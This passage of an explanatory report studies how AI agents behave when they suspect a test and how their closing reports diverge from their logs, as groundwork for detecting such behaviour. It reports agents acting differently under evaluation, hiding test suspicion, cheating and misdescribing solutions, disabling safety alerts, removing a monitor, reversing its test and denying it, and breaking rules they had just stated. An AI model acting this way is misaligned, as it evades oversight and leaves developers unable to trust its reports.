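People outside OpenAI have less evidence than the investigators had. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the notes to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR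 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine which training runs reinforced the behaviour.

There is good evidence that most of these agents wanted to learn about the scorer, weaker evidence about how many wanted that above all, and even weaker evidence about whether any meant to deceive people. The evidence can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR studied only agents that had found the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

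### When a model writes that it suspects a test

The ExploitGym agents knew they would be scored. Models also often write that they suspect they are being tested when nobody has told them so.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety test and in everyday use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and the researchers matched it with similar situations from anonymised Codex records. Depending on the model, the reasoning notes included a suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts at the test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the Codex episodes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

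All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain the poorer results, since a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction will ignore it.

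These figures alone could mislead, because the test and real cases match only approximately, and a model might guess the purpose correctly on the easier attempts. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed the prompt. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose changed success substantially, in opposite directions. This is unusually good evidence from outside a cue experiment that something models write in their notes affects what they do. The test still has some value, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

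Models' suspicions in real use that they were being tested were false, and could themselves cause problems, because a model that thinks a customer's database is fake may be careless with it. A comment on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* suggests that some of these suspicions arise when tools return errors or a file changes after the model last looked at it, which makes the situation seem staged.

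When a model writes that it may be in a test, this is fairly strong evidence that it has registered the possibility, because it would otherwise have little reason to write the remark. The absence of such a remark is weaker evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test, since suspecting one takes hardly any reasoning and a model can do it without writing anything down.

If a model wrote down its suspicions in 60% of the sessions where it had them and made similar remarks in 2% of its other sessions, a remark would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the model was suspicious from 50% to 97%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 29%. Nobody knows the real figures, because researchers can't observe the suspicions that models don't write down.

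There are several reasons to think that models recognise some tests without saying so in their reasoning notes. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. On agent tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, compared with 0.996 for people and 0.5 for guessing. All nine models guessed "test" too often, but they can often recognise a test when asked, even if they don't mention it unprompted. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

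Training might also remove a model's remarks about being tested without removing its suspicion. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warn that reasoning about tests and oversight may not stay legible in the notes as training continues. This makes a fall in written suspicion hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected fewer tests, or it may have written about fewer of its suspicions. A model may also leave few notes to search, or none. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that they were monitoring its notes, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no notes at all.

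A developer can learn more by changing what the model believes and watching what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The post reports a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

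### Closing reports that don't match the log

An agent usually ends a task with a short report on what it did. The developer can check much of that report against the commands, the code and the test results.

peralice came across false reports by accident. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat almost never, and the few runs that the automatic graders had flagged looked like mistakes by the graders. The model's descriptions of its solutions were convincing. But the code used slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The graders had been right, and the reports had nearly persuaded a person to overrule them. Counting these runs, the model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post doesn't say how many of the cheating runs came with a false description.

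*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's own offices that the company disclosed in October 2026. In the first, a researcher asked a GPT-6.1 Sol agent to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel and told it not to post there. The agent eventually applied the instruction not to post to the automatic alerts that tell staff about misbehaving agents, and had them switched off. In the second, a GPT-6 Astra agent copied code from a reference version that had no monitor. It also removed the monitor from the user's code and replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence.

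| Agent | What the record shows | What it told the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | It had safety alerts switched off | It had sent no messages |
| GPT-6 Astra, at the end | It removed the monitor and reversed the test | The work was done |
| GPT-6 Astra, when asked | The same | It had not removed the monitor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Its code used one set of numbers | It had used slightly different ones |

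Sol's report was true but incomplete. A developer who checked its statements against the log would have confirmed that the agent had posted nothing, and would still not have known about the alerts. This kind of check catches false statements, but to find omissions, the developer has to start from the log and ask what in it a user would have wanted to know.

Astra's denial was false, but it may have been a mistake. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, the agent had considered whether to protect the monitor and then read its task as permission to remove it, although another agent had told it not to switch the monitor off even temporarily. It had clearly registered that the monitor existed, but by the time the user asked, it could have lost track of the change or interpreted the question more narrowly. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for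 why either agent weakened the monitoring. It plans to rerun the agents many times from the same point, build paired tests and examine the agents' activations.

Notes sometimes make the distinction easier. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) mentions an agent that cheated on a task and then widened the margin of error on its result. As it did so, it reasoned in its notes about human review and wanted the result to look plausible. Without those notes, reviewers could have mistaken the wide margin for caution.

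Developers can also check whether the false claims mostly make the work look better than it was. If 19 out of 20 do, random slips are a very unlikely explanation. But honest mistakes can produce the same pattern. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will keep working and may discover its mistake, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and report success.

None of these cases shows what share of ordinary closing reports are false. The summary of METR's risk report lists deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 incidents, including 5 that could have fooled users even on closer review. But all 44 incidents involved misbehaviour, so the proportion can't be applied to ordinary sessions. The October cases come from a company that reports on its own systems and decides which cases to publish. In OpenAI's experiment with confessions, 4.4% of cases had a violation that the model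 didn't admit, but OpenAI had trained that model to confess, and the tasks were designed to provoke violations.

An agent can also state a rule correctly and then break it. Sečkár's AI-assisted blog post *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli* describes a benchmark by Alibaba Cloud and three universities that counted only violations confirmed by the logs of the services involved. In 510 of 2,846 violations, or 18%, the agent had stated the relevant rule before breaking it. In 156 of them, it had acknowledged that the step was forbidden or that it had no authority to take it. The figures come from one Alibaba model, judged by another. They also cover only violations, so they don't show whether agents that state a rule are more likely to follow it.

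### How far checked claims support unchecked ones

A developer who checks enough reports can estimate an upper limit on how often they are wrong. If 300 randomly chosen claims to have run the tests all turn out to be true, probably fewer than 1% of such claims are false. But this doesn't show that the agent's explanations in the same reports of why it chose one fix over another are equally reliable.

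That step also assumes that the agent is equally honest about things nobody can check, and that it has the information it is reporting. The audit condition gives a reason to doubt the first assumption, since audits deter only lies they might expose. The second may not hold either. The agent can usually reread its commands before it reports on them, but it may have no access to whatever made it prefer one fix over another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, correctly added 36 and 59 but misdescribed how it had done so.

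If an agent misreports a change that is plainly visible in its own session, a developer has little reason to believe its account of its motives. Accurate reports of visible changes remove that reason for doubt, but they don't establish that the account is true. Developers also need to check the reports against a log that the agent can't alter, as the forged commands in the Hugging Face case show.

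The developer can learn more about the agent's reasons by auditing claims that the agent has no cause to think anyone will check, and by testing what its explanations predict. Suppose Astra had admitted removing the monitor and explained that the reference code didn't have one. The developer could add a monitor to the reference code and run the same task a hundred times. If the agent still removed the monitor in most of the runs, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. If it now kept the monitor, the result would support the explanation.
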